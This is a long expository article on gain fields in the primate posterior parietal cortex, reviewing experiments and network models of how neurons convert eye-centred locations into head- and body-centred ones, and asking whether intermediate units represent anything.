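# Parietal gain fields and basis-function neurons: how the brain changes spatial coordinates, and whether the units in between represent anything

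## The problem of locating a target when the eyes move

The posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back and top of the brain, helps to turn what an animal senses into movements of its eyes and limbs. Many neurons there respond to light at a particular place on the retina, but how strongly they respond depends on where the eyes or head point. Neuroscientists call this scaling a gain field. Since the 1980s they have modelled such neurons as intermediate steps in a calculation that converts a location measured from the eye into one measured from the head, the body or the hand. The neurons also raise the philosophical question of whether a unit in the middle of a calculation represents anything, and if so, what.

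Suppose a person sits in a dark room with their head still, and a small light appears 10° to the right of where they are looking. If their eyes point 20° to the left, the light is 10° to the left of the nose. If their eyes point 20° to the right, it is 30° to the right of the nose. The light strikes the same spot on the retina both times, but the hand must reach to places 40° apart to touch it. The brain therefore also has to use a signal about the position of the eyes.

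A reference frame is an origin and a set of axes used to specify a location. The retina supplies the light's location in an eye-centred frame (often called "retinotopic"), relative to the point of gaze. A head-centred frame has its zero point at the person's nose. Chang (2013), in *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions*, applies the idea to single neurons: a neuron uses an eye-centred frame if the region of space it responds to stays fixed to a place on the retina, and an arm-centred frame if that region stays fixed to the arm. Other neurons use frames fixed to the world or to an object. For some neurons, the preferred region shifts only part of the way when the eyes move, so the frame fits no body part exactly, and Chang calls it intermediate.

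Along one horizontal line, with rightward angles positive, a simple sum relates the two frames in the example:

*a* = *r* + *e*

Here *a* is the head-centred location of the light, *r* is its retinal location and *e* is the position of the eyes in the head. The two cases above are 10° − 20° = −10° and 10° + 20° = 30°. Adding the position of the head on the trunk gives a body-centred location, and further steps give the location relative to the arm and finally the joint angles that would bring the hand to the light. Pouget and Sejnowski (1997) describe this sequence of reference frames in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, but doubt that the brain must compute each frame in turn with a separate group of neurons.

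### Why the sum is only an approximation

Eyes and heads rotate, and rotations in three dimensions do not add like numbers. *Reference Frame Transformations*, a set of course notes from York University, therefore replaces "added to" with "rotated by". The size of the error depends on the angles. If the eyes point 20° up and a light lies 20° to the right of gaze, measured in the eye's own tilted frame, addition puts the light 20° right and 20° up from straight ahead of the head. Its true direction is about 21° right and 19° up. If both angles are 40°, the true direction is about 48° right and 29° up, so addition is off by about 8° horizontally and more than 10° vertically. Addition puts the light too high because a plane tilted upward in front of the face still meets the horizon at the sides, so a light far to the right in that plane is lower than one straight ahead in it.

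Pouget and Sejnowski consider the sum reasonably accurate for angles below 40°, the range that most experiments use. Outside the laboratory, people turn their head and eyes together through much larger angles, where the approximation fails badly.

The brain can't avoid the difficulty by coding only displacements, such as "move the hand this far to the right of where it is now", because the reference frames of the eye, head and body rotate relative to one another, which gives a displacement a different direction in each frame. Displacements would be enough if the frames shifted without rotating. In the example from York University, a person who looks straight ahead and reaches forward makes a movement that is forward relative to the eye, head and body. If the same person looks 90° to the right and makes the same reach, the movement is leftward relative to gaze.

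People's reaches indicate that the brain takes this geometry into account. The York notes describe a comparison of two models of visually guided reaching. The first converted visual coordinates directly into shoulder coordinates, ignoring the effects of rotation, and predicted errors in the direction and depth of the reach that varied with the starting position of the eyes. The second included the full linkage of eye, head and shoulder and predicted accurate reaches. Real reaches were noisy but showed none of the errors the first model predicted, even early in the movement, before feedback from the limb could have corrected them.

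Direction alone cannot guide a hand to a cup, because the visual signal is two-dimensional and the motor signal is three-dimensional (Fiehler, 2023). A network model in *Simulating the Cortical 3D Visuomotor Transformation of Reach Depth* therefore receives signals for eye position, head position and vergence. Vergence is the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight, which varies with the distance of the point they fixate. Most gain-field theory still uses the one-dimensional sum, because the main difficulty for neurons already appears there.

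### From angles to firing rates

That difficulty comes from the form in which neurons carry *r* and *e*. A neuron emits brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second, which experimenters usually count over a few hundred milliseconds. A visual neuron's receptive field is the range of stimulus locations to which it responds. Within that range the average rate typically rises to a peak at one preferred location and falls away on either side. A common description of this bell-shaped tuning curve is the Gaussian function

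*f*(*r*) = *k* exp(−(*r* − *r*₀)² / 2σ²)

in which *r*₀ is the preferred location, σ sets the width of the bell and *k* the height of its peak.

The firing rate of one such neuron gives little information about where a light is. If its bell-shaped tuning curve has a σ of 18°, it fires at 61% of its maximum whether a light is 18° to the left or 18° to the right of its preferred location. A dim light at the preferred location might produce the same rate. The rate also varies between presentations of the same stimulus. In an example from Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000), a neuron that averages 20 spikes per second produces 18 on one presentation and 22 on another.

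The nervous system copes by using many neurons with overlapping tuning curves, an arrangement called a population code. Pouget and colleagues illustrate it with 64 hypothetical neurons that respond to the direction of a moving object, and the same scheme applies to location. If an experimenter lines the neurons up by their preferred values and plots their firing rates, the plot looks like a noisy hill with its top near the true value. The experimenter can estimate that value by averaging the preferred values, giving more weight to neurons that fire more, or by sliding a smooth template along the hill until it fits best. Losing one neuron barely changes the estimate. The neurons that most affect it are those for which the stimulus lies on the steep flank of the tuning curve, where a small change in location causes a large change in firing rate, rather than the most active ones.

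An experimenter can apply any estimation method to the recorded firing rates, but a downstream neuron receives only the spikes that arrive through its connections, which vary in strength. In the simplest models, the neuron takes a weighted sum of these spikes. "Readout" here means a downstream unit that sums the activities of many units in this way.

The visual receptive fields of parietal neurons are bell-shaped and on average about 44° across, well short of the whole visual field. Pouget and Sejnowski found that they therefore do not fit a code in which firing rates rise in direct proportion to *r* and to *e*, which would let a readout compute *a* = *r* + *e* by adding. Some neurons in the premotor cortex, a region at the front of the brain that prepares movements, have visual receptive fields fixed to a patch of skin on the face. To produce their bell-shaped responses to *a*, the brain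 has to combine bell-shaped responses to *r* with signals about *e*.

No readout can do this by adding a signal that depends only on *r* to one that depends only on *e*. Four situations illustrate this for an output neuron that should respond most to a light straight ahead of the head, with a σ of 18°, the width Pouget and Sejnowski used in their simulations.

| Retinal location *r* | Eye position *e* | Head-centred location *a* | Required response |
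|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | +20° | 0° | 100% of maximum |
| +20° | −20° | 0° | 100% of maximum |
| +20° | +20° | +40° | about 8% |
| −20° | −20° | −40° | about 8% |

The first two rows together contain each value of *r* once and each value of *e* once, and so do the last two. If the response is a function of *r* plus a function of *e*, the total over the first two rows must therefore equal the total over the last two, whatever the functions and weights. But the task requires a total of 200% from the first pair and about 17% from the second. A threshold on the output neuron does not help, because the first two sums would both have to lie above the threshold and the last two below it, which is impossible if the totals are equal.

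Some units must therefore combine *r* and *e* nonlinearly before the final sum. A neuron does this when eye position multiplies its visual response. Pouget and Sejnowski proposed that parietal neurons of this kind serve as basis functions, meaning that weighted sums of their responses can produce many different outputs.

Several neighbouring parietal areas contain neurons that combine visual and postural signals. *Thinking in spatial terms*, a 2013 review, places area 7a, whose neurons respond mainly to a stimulus's location, in the rear part of the inferior parietal lobule. It places the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) next to 7a, in one bank of a long groove called the intraparietal sulcus. *Cognition in Sensorimotor Control*, a 2019 review, reports that LIP is active mainly in connection with eye movements and that its neurons encode the goals of those movements in eye-centred coordinates.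 Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) respond both to touch on the face and to visual stimuli. *Multisensory maps in parietal cortex* reports that when the eyes turn, most VIP visual receptive fields shift partly or fully towards the matching patch of skin. The parietal reach region, which includes parts of the medial intraparietal area and of area V6A, is more active when an animal plans to reach.

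### What it would mean for such a unit to represent something

Neuroscientists routinely write that a neuron "codes for" or "represents" a location. Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle and its content. For Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries the content, and a representation has any effects in the brain through its vehicle. The content is how the state represents things as being, and it comes with a condition under which the representation is accurate. In the reaching example, the vehicle might be a hill of activity across many neurons, and its content might be that the light is 30° to the right of the head. If the eye-position signal were wrong by 10°, the hill would form in the wrong place, the hand would miss, and the state would misrepresent where the light is.

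Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows a pattern of firing across a layer of cortex, and not only a single cell, to be a vehicle. The definition alone therefore doesn't settle whether the neurons in such a pattern also have their own contents.

On most accounts, a state must do more than correlate with something in the world to count as a representation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tree rings, whose number tracks the tree's age. A passer-by can use them to work out the age, but nothing in the tree uses them. Many theorists therefore require a consumer, a downstream mechanism that uses the state. In reaching, the consumer would be whatever takes the readout and moves the arm.

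Philosophers disagree about how much the consumer determines what a state represents. The best-known theories that ground content in biological function hold that the consumer fixes it. Shea does not require a distinct consumer and asks whether the system as a whole exploits some relation between its internal states and the world, such as a reliable correlation, to carry out its task. Egan argues that such relations constrain content but always leave more than one candidate, and that the scientist's explanatory purposes determine the choice among them. The disagreement matters for a parietal neuron because its activity correlates with several things at once and several readouts may use it.

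A neuron that fires most when a light lies 10° to the right of gaze and the eyes point far to the right can be interpreted in three ways. On the conjunctive reading, it represents a combination, roughly "stimulus here on the retina and eyes pointing there". On the no-content reading, it represents nothing itself and is only a causal relay between states that may represent things. On the intermediate-stage reading, it has no content of its own but contributes to a population that does.

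The question also arises for transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, because their layers contain hidden units called MLP neurons. These can combine several input quantities nonlinearly before a weighted sum passes the result on. Researchers often describe such a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. The neuron may represent what they describe, or it may only be a relay that becomes active under those conditions.

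## What parietal neurons do when the eyes, head or hand move

Neuroscientists had reason to expect parietal receptive fields to stay fixed to the outside world. With the head still, such a neuron would respond to a light at one place in the room wherever the eyes pointed. People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex can miss objects they reach for and have trouble finding their way, and healthy people see a stable world although every eye movement shifts the image on the retina. Andersen recalls in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that he started with this expectation as a young researcher in Vernon Mountcastle's laboratory at Johns Hopkins.

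Andersen and Mountcastle (1983), in *The Influence of the Angle of Gaze upon the Excitability*, looked for such neurons in area 7a of macaque monkeys. The monkey watched a small light on a screen and got a drink for releasing a key when the light dimmed. It could not turn its head, so the light's position determined the position of its eyes. During each trial, a 6° square of light appeared at a constant distance and direction from the first light, for instance 10° above it. The square therefore fell on the same part of the retina wherever the monkey looked, and a neuron that received only retinal signals would have responded equally every time.

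Of 72 neurons, 44 (61%) responded differently depending on the direction of gaze. The true share may be higher, because the experimenters tested many of the other 28 with shifts of only 10° or along a single line. Among 38 neurons, the median neuron fired 3.8 times as strongly at one gaze direction as at another 20° away. The experimenters generally measured this difference over the steepest part of a neuron's curve, so the figure is closer to a maximum than to an average. In about half the neurons the response changed smoothly from one side to the other, and in the rest it was strongest or weakest when the monkey looked straight ahead.

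Turning the eyes changes other things too, such as the background that falls on the retina. Andersen and Mountcastle repeated the test in darkness with 12 neurons, and the responses still differed between gaze directions. They also compared lights at matched distances from the centre of the screen to rule out differences in brightness and focus. In a later control, monkeys looked through prisms that made them turn their eyes while the fixation light and the background stayed in place. The effect of gaze direction persisted in 11 of 12 cells.

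A world-fixed receptive field could have produced the same result, because the test light moved across the screen together with the gaze. Andersen and Mountcastle could check this in 25 of the 44 neurons, and in all 25 the edge of the receptive field moved with the eyes. The check was fairly coarse, because the receptive fields were so large that they could find both edges in only six neurons. They described a "conjunctive interaction" between retinal position and gaze direction.

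The gain fields also depended on what the monkey was doing. When the animals sat alert but had no task, gaze direction affected only 5 of 48 neurons, although 32 of the 48 still responded to the light. Mountcastle thought the scaling helped the brain direct attention, while Andersen thought it served to change coordinates. Andersen writes that their paper had "essentially no discussion" because of this disagreement. The result fits both views, since an animal usually attends to what it is about to look at or reach for. The comparison without a task was probably less sensitive, because the experimenters could only use the directions in which the monkeys happened to look.

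### Multiplying or adding

Andersen, Essick and Siegel (1985) mapped the effect more thoroughly. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes the method. The experimenters located a neuron's receptive field while the monkey looked straight ahead. They then flashed a light at the spot on the retina that had produced the strongest response, while the monkey fixated each of nine points in a three-by-three grid, 20° apart. One neuron with a receptive field below and to the right of the point of gaze responded strongly when the monkey looked 20° up and to the left, more weakly when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right.

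Nine responses to a light at one retinal spot show that eye position matters, but not how it combines with the visual signal. For that, the experimenters have to move the light across the whole receptive field at several eye positions. If the neuron added the two signals, turning the eyes would raise or lower the entire tuning curve by a constant amount. A neuron that fires 40 spikes per second at its preferred location and 2 at the edge of its receptive field would go to, say, 80 and 42. If it multiplied them, the rates would go to 80 and 4. The recorded curves changed most at the peak and hardly at all near zero, and the peak stayed at the same retinal location. Andersen and Zipser therefore modelled the response as a product:

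firing rate = *G*(*e*) × *W*(*r*)

Here *W* is the tuning curve for retinal location and *G* is the gain, which depends on eye position. How neurons could multiply the two is a separate problem.

The product gives a neuron a limited preference for a place relative to the head. One cell responded best to a light 20° below straight ahead, but only when the monkey looked down. Andersen and Zipser reported that they had found no cell that preferred the same head-centred place at all eye positions, and concluded that the brain must encode head-centred location across many neurons.

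There is little direct evidence that parietal neurons multiply visual and eye-position signals. Pouget and Sejnowski point out that the 1985 study mapped receptive fields at several gaze angles in only seven cells, though a multiplicative model fit all seven best. For a larger group, the study used an indirect test. Neurons fire at a background rate even without a test light, and in many parietal neurons this rate also changes with eye position. If a neuron merely added the two signals, the light would evoke the same number of extra spikes at every eye position, even if the background rate changed.

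Pouget and Sejnowski took their figures from Andersen and Zipser's analysis, though the percentages the two papers print differ slightly. They appear to describe the same three groups:

| Effect of eye position | Pouget and Sejnowski's interpretation | Their count | Andersen and Zipser's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the light changes, background stays steady | Multiplication, not addition | 43% | 48% |
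| Response and background change in different ways | More complex than multiplication | 28% | 24% |
| Response and background change in parallel | Undecided | 29% | 28% |

In one cell with a complex interaction, the extra response to the light shrank as the eyes moved up and to the right. Pouget and Sejnowski suggest that the eye-position signal alone drove this cell to its maximum firing rate, so the visual signal could not raise it further.

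On either count, a little over 70% of the cells combined the two signals nonlinearly, as a head-centred readout requires. These percentages exclude the roughly one-fifth of gain-modulated cells whose overall firing was not even roughly a planar function of eye position, so they do not give the share of all parietal neurons that multiply the two signals.

### Planes and S-shaped curves

Experimenters describe the shape of *G* by plotting the nine firing rates as heights against horizontal and vertical eye position. The gain field is planar if a tilted plane fits the heights. Andersen and Zipser did this for 87 neurons, 16 of which had no gain field for the response to light. Of the remaining 71, 39% were planar. Another 38% had a planar component, meaning the heights followed an overall tilt but departed from the plane by more than trial-to-trial variation could explain. The other 23% had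 no overall tilt and usually responded most at one of the nine positions.

Andersen, Bracewell and colleagues (1990), in *Eye Position Effects on Visual, Memory, and Saccade-Related Activity*, extended the method to eye movements. They recorded 91 cells, 55 in LIP and 36 in area 7a. After a brief flash of light, the monkey remembered where it had been and, after a delay, moved its eyes there in the dark. Eye position scaled activity during the flash, the delay and the movement, usually in the same direction for all three in a given cell. For the response to the flash, 47% of the gain fields were planar, 28% had a planar component and 25% had no planar component. With background firing included, the figures were 38%, 47% and 15%. Pouget and Sejnowski summarise this work as about 40% planar, 40% with a planar component and 20% with none.

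Chance cannot account for these results. Andersen and colleagues ran the same analysis on 100 sets of random numbers and found no gain field in 93 of them and a planar one in only 2. On average, 34% of the real cells had no gain field.

The word "planar" nevertheless claims more than nine points can establish. Pouget and Sejnowski propose that the gain is really a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then rises and levels off:

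*G*(*e*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*e* − *e*₀) / *T*))

The curve is steepest at *e*₀, and *T* sets how gradually it rises. The nine fixation points cover only three horizontal positions, −20°, 0° and +20°. If the gain changes only with horizontal eye position, *e*₀ is straight ahead and *T* is 8° (the value in their simulations), the gain at those positions is 8%, 50% and 92% of its maximum. These values are equally spaced, so they lie exactly on a straight line. At +10° the line gives 71% and the sigmoid 78%, a difference that noisy firing rates could easily hide. At +40° the line gives an impossible 135% and the sigmoid 99%, but the experimenters did not test that far out.

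If the steepest point lies 10° to the right instead, the gains at the same three positions are 2%, 22% and 78%. The steps are unequal, but the gain still rises from left to right, so the analysis would yield a planar component with some misfit. Both large classes in the data could therefore consist of neurons with sigmoidal gain.

The distinction matters because bell-shaped receptive fields multiplied by straight-line gains do not form a set of basis functions. Pouget and Sejnowski therefore looked for signs that the gain levels off within the range of eye movements. They fitted a plane to the gain fields of 174 cells from area 7a, so that the firing rate was

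*αe*ₓ + *βe*ᵧ + *γ*

where *e*ₓ and *e*ᵧ are horizontal and vertical eye position and *γ* is the rate when the monkey looks straight ahead. The rate falls fastest in one direction, by √(*α*² + *β*²) for each degree, and so reaches zero at an angle of *γ* / √(*α*² + *β*²). A cell that fires at 20 spikes per second straight ahead and loses half a spike per second with each degree would fall silent at 40°.

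Many of the 174 cells had silencing angles within 40°, the range over which the eyes normally move. Because a firing rate cannot go below zero, the gain of these cells must flatten out within that range. Two large groups had silencing angles beyond 80°, well past the eye's physical limit of about 50°. Those cells might be truly linear, or they might be sigmoid cells already close to their maximum at 20°.

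The estimate assumes that the firing rate keeps falling in a straight line beyond the tested positions. In the 1990 recordings, which give a rougher comparison, the firing rate varied on average by 42% of its maximum over 30° along the horizontal or vertical axis. If its rate fell in a straight line, a cell with that average would fall silent about 56° from straight ahead along that axis, just outside the eye's range, or somewhat sooner if its gain changes fastest along a diagonal. The firing rate therefore probably levels off at zero in many cells but not in all. Pouget and Sejnowski had only indirect evidence that the rate also levels off at the top. It came from a 1996 study by Squatrito and Maioli, who found that sigmoids best describe cells in area 7a that respond to eye position alone.

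Later reviewers have been more sceptical that gain fields are planar. In *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space*, Lehky, Sereno and Sereno (2016) note that nobody had measured gain fields at high resolution with a large sample of gaze directions, and they consider most published examples more complicated than a plane. In *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation*, Navarro, Mender and colleagues (2018) review an experiment in which eye position affected about 56% of cells in area V6A. Of those, 73% had peaked gain fields and 27% had planar ones. The shape may matter less than this debate suggests, because Lehky and colleagues could recover eye position from simulated populations with each kind of gain field they tried, including planar and sigmoidal ones.

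### Gains that line up

To work out where something is relative to the body, the brain also needs to take into account where the head points. Brotchie, Andersen, Snyder and Goodman (1995) compared how turning the eyes and turning the head affected parietal neurons in monkeys. Head position strongly changed the neurons' visual and eye-movement activity, and in individual neurons it had the same effect as eye position.

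If *n* is the angle of the head on the trunk, the gain of such a cell can be written as *G*(*αe* + *βn*), where *α* and *β* are its sensitivities to the two angles. These can differ in size or sign, so a cell might respond strongly to eye position and weakly to head position, or prefer the eyes to the right and the head to the left. When *α* and *β* are equal, the gain depends only on *e* + *n*, the direction of gaze relative to the trunk. The cell then has the same gain whether the eyes turn 20° to the right, the head does, or each turns 10°, so its firing rate carries no information about how the animal divided the turn.

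A target's location relative to the body is *r* + *e* + *n*, where *r* is its retinal location, *e* is the position of the eyes in the head and *n* is the position of the head on the body. The brain can therefore compute this location from retinal location and gaze direction (*e* + *n*). It does not need eye and head position separately. Andersen (1995), in *Encoding of Intention and Spatial Location in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, describes a parietal code for space that combines visual and auditory signals with signals about eye and head position, including some from the neck.

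A similar match, with the opposite sign, occurs in the parietal reach region. Chang, Papadimitriou and Snyder (2009) varied monkeys' gaze and hand positions before a reach. *Fields of Gain in the Brain*, Blohm and Crawford's (2009) commentary on the experiment, reports that the receptive fields tended to stay fixed relative to gaze, and that both gaze and hand position scaled the responses. The two gains in each neuron were opposite and about equally strong, so if moving the gaze to the right raised a cell's response, moving the hand to the right lowered it by about as much.

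The gain of such a cell depends on *g* − *h*, the distance from the hand to the point of gaze, where *g* and *h* are the positions of gaze and hand on the same scale. If gaze and hand both move 10° to the right, the gain stays the same. The brain needs this distance to plan a reach. The required movement is *r* + (*g* − *h*), where *r* is the target's position relative to gaze. If a target lies 10° to the right of gaze, and gaze is 20° to the right of the hand, the hand must move 30° to the right, wherever gaze and hand started.

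Chang and colleagues tested the interpretation by replacing the separate eye and hand terms in their statistical model with a single term for eye-hand distance. The simpler model explained the data nearly as well, and better after adjusting for the number of terms. Blohm and Crawford take this to mean that the brain could compute the reach in one step, without first locating the target relative to the body and then subtracting hand position. They add that the monkeys' heads were fixed and that gaze and hand positions were measured only on a flat screen, so the data do not show how the cells would handle depth or large rotations. The match between the gains is also a correlation, so it does not by itself prove that the brain uses them.

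Matched gains narrow the description of what an individual cell responds to. A conjunctive reading of a reach-region neuron would be something like "target here on the retina, and hand this far from the point of gaze", rather than separate conditions on eye position and hand position.

### Gain fields outside the parietal cortex

Gain fields are common well beyond the areas that plan movements. Lehky and colleagues list reports from the primary visual cortex (V1), V2, V3, V4 and the motion area MT. They also list reports from the frontal eye fields, which help to control eye movements, and from the premotor cortex, prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. Outside the cortex, eye position also affects visual responses in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to V1, and in the superior colliculus, which helps to direct the eyes.

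Gain fields also occur in the anterior inferotemporal cortex, an area associated with recognising objects. Sereno and colleagues estimated eye position from recordings there and in LIP, and obtained the more accurate map from LIP. In simulations that reproduced both maps, Lehky and colleagues found that the inferotemporal gain fields changed over shorter distances and clustered more around the centre of gaze than those in LIP. They suggest that the inferotemporal area uses spatial information to recognise and remember scenes, which requires less precision than guiding a hand or an eye. A neuron's gain field is therefore weak evidence that the neuron helps to convert coordinates for movement.

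Blohm and Crawford note that vergence, target distance, colour contrast and the reliability of the sensory signal also scale neural responses. They report that some researchers regard gain fields as a general method of computation in the brain.

### Eye-centred, head-centred and in between

Andersen and Mountcastle found only receptive fields that moved with the eyes, but later experimenters found exceptions. In 1993 Galletti, Battaglini and Fattori recorded in the parieto-occipital area, where the parietal cortex meets the visual cortex at the back of the brain. According to Navarro and colleagues, 11% of the neurons there had receptive fields that were not completely eye-centred, and six neurons were clearly head-centred. A 2005 study by Mullette-Gillman, Cohen and Groh found many more in and around LIP, where 33% of the neurons that responded to visual targets were eye-centred, 18% were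 head-centred and 49% fitted neither description.

*Motor-Related Signals in the Intraparietal Cortex Encode Locations in a Hybrid* gives a possible reason for the disagreement. It describes recordings from 275 neurons in monkeys that moved their eyes towards lights and sounds. The recordings showed a mixture of eye-centred and head-centred coding throughout the task. The paper argues that earlier experimenters missed responses that did not follow the eyes because they had sampled receptive fields in a way that favoured eye-centred results.

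Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates*, mapped the fields in more detail, recording from LIP and the frontal eye fields of the same three monkeys. For each neuron, they flashed small squares over a two-dimensional grid fitted to its receptive field while the monkey looked at one point and then at another, usually 15° away. They divided the distance the receptive field's centre moved by the distance the eyes moved. A result of 1 means the field moved fully with the eyes, and 0 means it stayed fixed relative to the head.

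The average was 0.68 for 280 neurons in LIP and 0.65 for 242 in the frontal eye fields. After a 15° eye movement, a receptive field with a value of 0.68 would shift by about 10°. Individual values clustered near 1 and trailed off towards 0, and only a small fraction of the neurons were fully head-centred. When Yang and colleagues used only the most responsive part of each receptive field, the averages rose to between 0.73 and 0.74. The two areas did not differ significantly.

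The objection about sampling applies less to these maps than to earlier recordings, but it is still unclear how many neurons are head-centred. The monkeys in this experiment could ignore the flashed squares. In the experiments that found more head-centred coding in the same areas, the monkeys had to look towards the targets, and some trials used sounds, which the ears locate relative to the head. Yang and colleagues suggest that attention and sound may both shift receptive fields towards head-centred coordinates. They cite a similar discrepancy in VIP, where one group found more eye-centred receptive fields than another, possibly because its monkeys paid less attention to the stimuli.

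Eye-centred coding creates a problem when an animal must track an object across an eye movement. In *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, So and Shadlen studied LIP neurons whose activity reflects a decision in progress. When the monkey shifted its gaze before it had seen all the evidence, this activity moved to different LIP neurons, allowing the decision about the object to continue.

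Yang and colleagues conclude that if few cells in LIP and the frontal eye fields are head-centred, any contribution these areas make to locating a target relative to the head must come mainly from eye-centred cells and their gain fields. Feedback from head-centred neurons in VIP could explain why receptive fields in LIP shift part of the way towards head-centred coordinates. But they leave open how making LIP only slightly more head-centred would help the brain if gain fields already allow VIP to form fully head-centred receptive fields.

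## Where the multiplication comes from

Many parietal cells respond roughly as if they multiplied a visual signal by an eye-position signal. But the standard simplified neuron only adds its inputs and converts the total into a firing rate. In 1988 the cognitive scientist David Zipser and Andersen found that a network of such units could develop gain fields that nobody had built in. They trained the network to locate a light relative to the head, then compared the units in its middle layer with cells from area 7a.

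### A network that develops gain fields

Andersen and Zipser describe a three-layer version. The input layer has four eye-position units and 100 retinal units, whose bell-shaped receptive fields are centred on a 10 × 10 grid with 8° spacing. Two of the eye-position units signal horizontal position and two signal vertical position. In each pair, one unit becomes more active as the eyes turn one way, and the other becomes more active as they turn the opposite way. All 104 inputs connect to a hidden layer, which had nine units in the simulations they show in full. The hidden units connect to two or four output units.

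Each hidden or output unit computes its activity *o* from the activities *s*ᵢ of the units that feed it:

*o* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + *b*)))

The weights *w*ᵢ can be positive or negative, and the bias *b* sets how easily the unit becomes active. Nothing in the formula multiplies a retinal signal by an eye-position signal.

Training began with random weights. On each trial the program picked a retinal location and an eye position at random and compared the network's output with the correct head-centred location. The back-propagation algorithm then worked backwards through the layers, calculating how each weight contributed to the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. After about 1,000 trials the error was smaller than the 8° spacing of the retinal units, and with longer training it almost disappeared.

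*The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* (Zipser, 1989) compares two output formats. In the monotonic format, an output unit's activity rises or falls steadily with head-centred location. This matches the signal that eye-position cells would give if the animal looked straight at the light, so moving the eyes there could supply the correct answer. In the Gaussian format, each output unit has a bell-shaped tuning curve for head-centred location.

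In both cases the hidden units' receptive fields stayed fixed to the retina while eye position scaled their activity. Zipser compared the shapes of the gain fields:

| | Hidden units, monotonic output | Hidden units, Gaussian output | Area 7a cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar, with background activity included | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Planar or monotonic, response to the light only | 78% | 36% | 55% |

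The receptive fields were also alike in that they were large and some had several peaks. Andersen and Zipser call this comparison qualitative, and the most irregular cells resembled untrained hidden units. The model also failed to produce peaked gain fields. Andersen and Zipser suggest that the cells that have them may play no part in this coordinate change. If so, the failure doesn't count against the model, but the model explains fewer of the cells.

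Another weakness of the monotonic result is that this version of the task does not require gain fields. A weighted sum of the retinal units can rise steadily with retinal location, and an output unit could add an eye-position signal to it. The gain fields therefore probably came from forcing all the information through a few sigmoid units. Only the Gaussian format requires a nonlinear combination of the two signals. Neither format closely matched the cells' responses to light, and Andersen and Zipser raise the possibility that the parietal cortex serves outputs of both kinds.

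### How adding can look like multiplying

The hidden units acquire gain fields because the sigmoid is curved. Suppose a light adds 1 to a unit's total input, and the eye-position signal and bias together add the amount in the first column below. The table shows activity as a percentage of the unit's maximum.

| Input from eye position and bias | Activity without the light | Activity with the light | Increase caused by the light |
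|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |

In the first three rows, each step in eye position multiplies the effect of the light by about two and a half. At this low end the sigmoid is almost an exponential function, and the exponential of a sum is a product: exp(*v* + *u*) = exp(*v*) × exp(*u*). Around the middle of the curve, the unit adds instead of multiplying, and the light adds the same amount at both eye positions. Near the top, the eye-position signal already brings the unit close to its maximum, so the effect of the light shrinks as the background grows. MLP neurons in transformers also apply a nonlinear function to a sum, so they could approximate multiplication in the same way.

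Andersen and Zipser used these three ranges to explain why background firing and visual responses vary together in some parietal cells and differently in others. When training could adjust the biases, the background and the response to the light mostly rose and fell together. When they fixed the biases to keep background activity low, eye position scaled the visual response and barely changed the background. Gaussian outputs produced more irregular combinations. Area 7a contains cells of each kind. The background stayed steady in about half of the cells with planar gain fields, so Andersen and Zipser inferred that about half the cells receive inhibition that learning does not adjust. The inference is loose because each group of cells matches a different version of the model.

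### Other ways to train the network

Back-propagation is an unlikely account of how the brain learns, because it would need a separate error signal for each hidden unit to travel backwards along nerve fibres. Zipser claimed only that the brain might have some analogous procedure.

Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, replaced it with learning from reward. Their network has 64 retinal units and 32 eye-position units. Each hidden or output unit is either on (*x* = 1) or off (*x* = 0), at random, with a probability *p* of being on that depends on its summed input. After each trial, every connection in the network receives the same reward *q*, which ranges from 0 for an error of more than 80° to 1 for a correct answer. A connection from a unit with activity *s* then changes by

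Δ*w* = *ρs* [*q*(*x* − *p*) + *λ*(1 − *q*)(1 − *x* − *p*)]

where *ρ* sets the speed of learning and *λ* the strength of the penalty (typically 0.3 and 0.01). Suppose a unit had a 30% chance of turning on and did so. With full reward, the term in brackets is +0.7, which makes the unit more likely to turn on when the same input recurs. With no reward it is −0.003, which makes it slightly less likely. Apart from *q*, which a single pathway could broadcast, the rule uses only information available at the connection itself.

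*A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation* (1991) describes two networks trained with a reward signal. They learned the task about as fast as a network trained by back-propagation, though more erratically. Their hidden units had large receptive fields and largely planar gain fields, and resembled area 7a cells to about the same degree as those in the original model. The reward still depends on how far the answer is from the correct one, but an animal could detect this error by looking or reaching towards the target and missing.

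What a network is trained to output also affects its hidden units. Xing and Andersen (2000), in *Models of the Posterior Parietal Cortex Which Perform Multimodal Integration*, found that networks trained to give a target's location in several reference frames matched parietal cells better than networks trained to give it in one. Training still fits the hidden units to those particular outputs, whereas a general set of basis functions can be used to compute outputs not specified in advance.

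Some models learn without a target signal. Navarro and colleagues review one in which units compete to respond to each input, so that different units come to respond most strongly to different combinations of retinal location and eye position. A second learning rule links combinations that occur close together in time. If the eyes move while the head and the light stay still, successive combinations correspond to the same head-centred location, and a unit that responds to all of them becomes head-centred.

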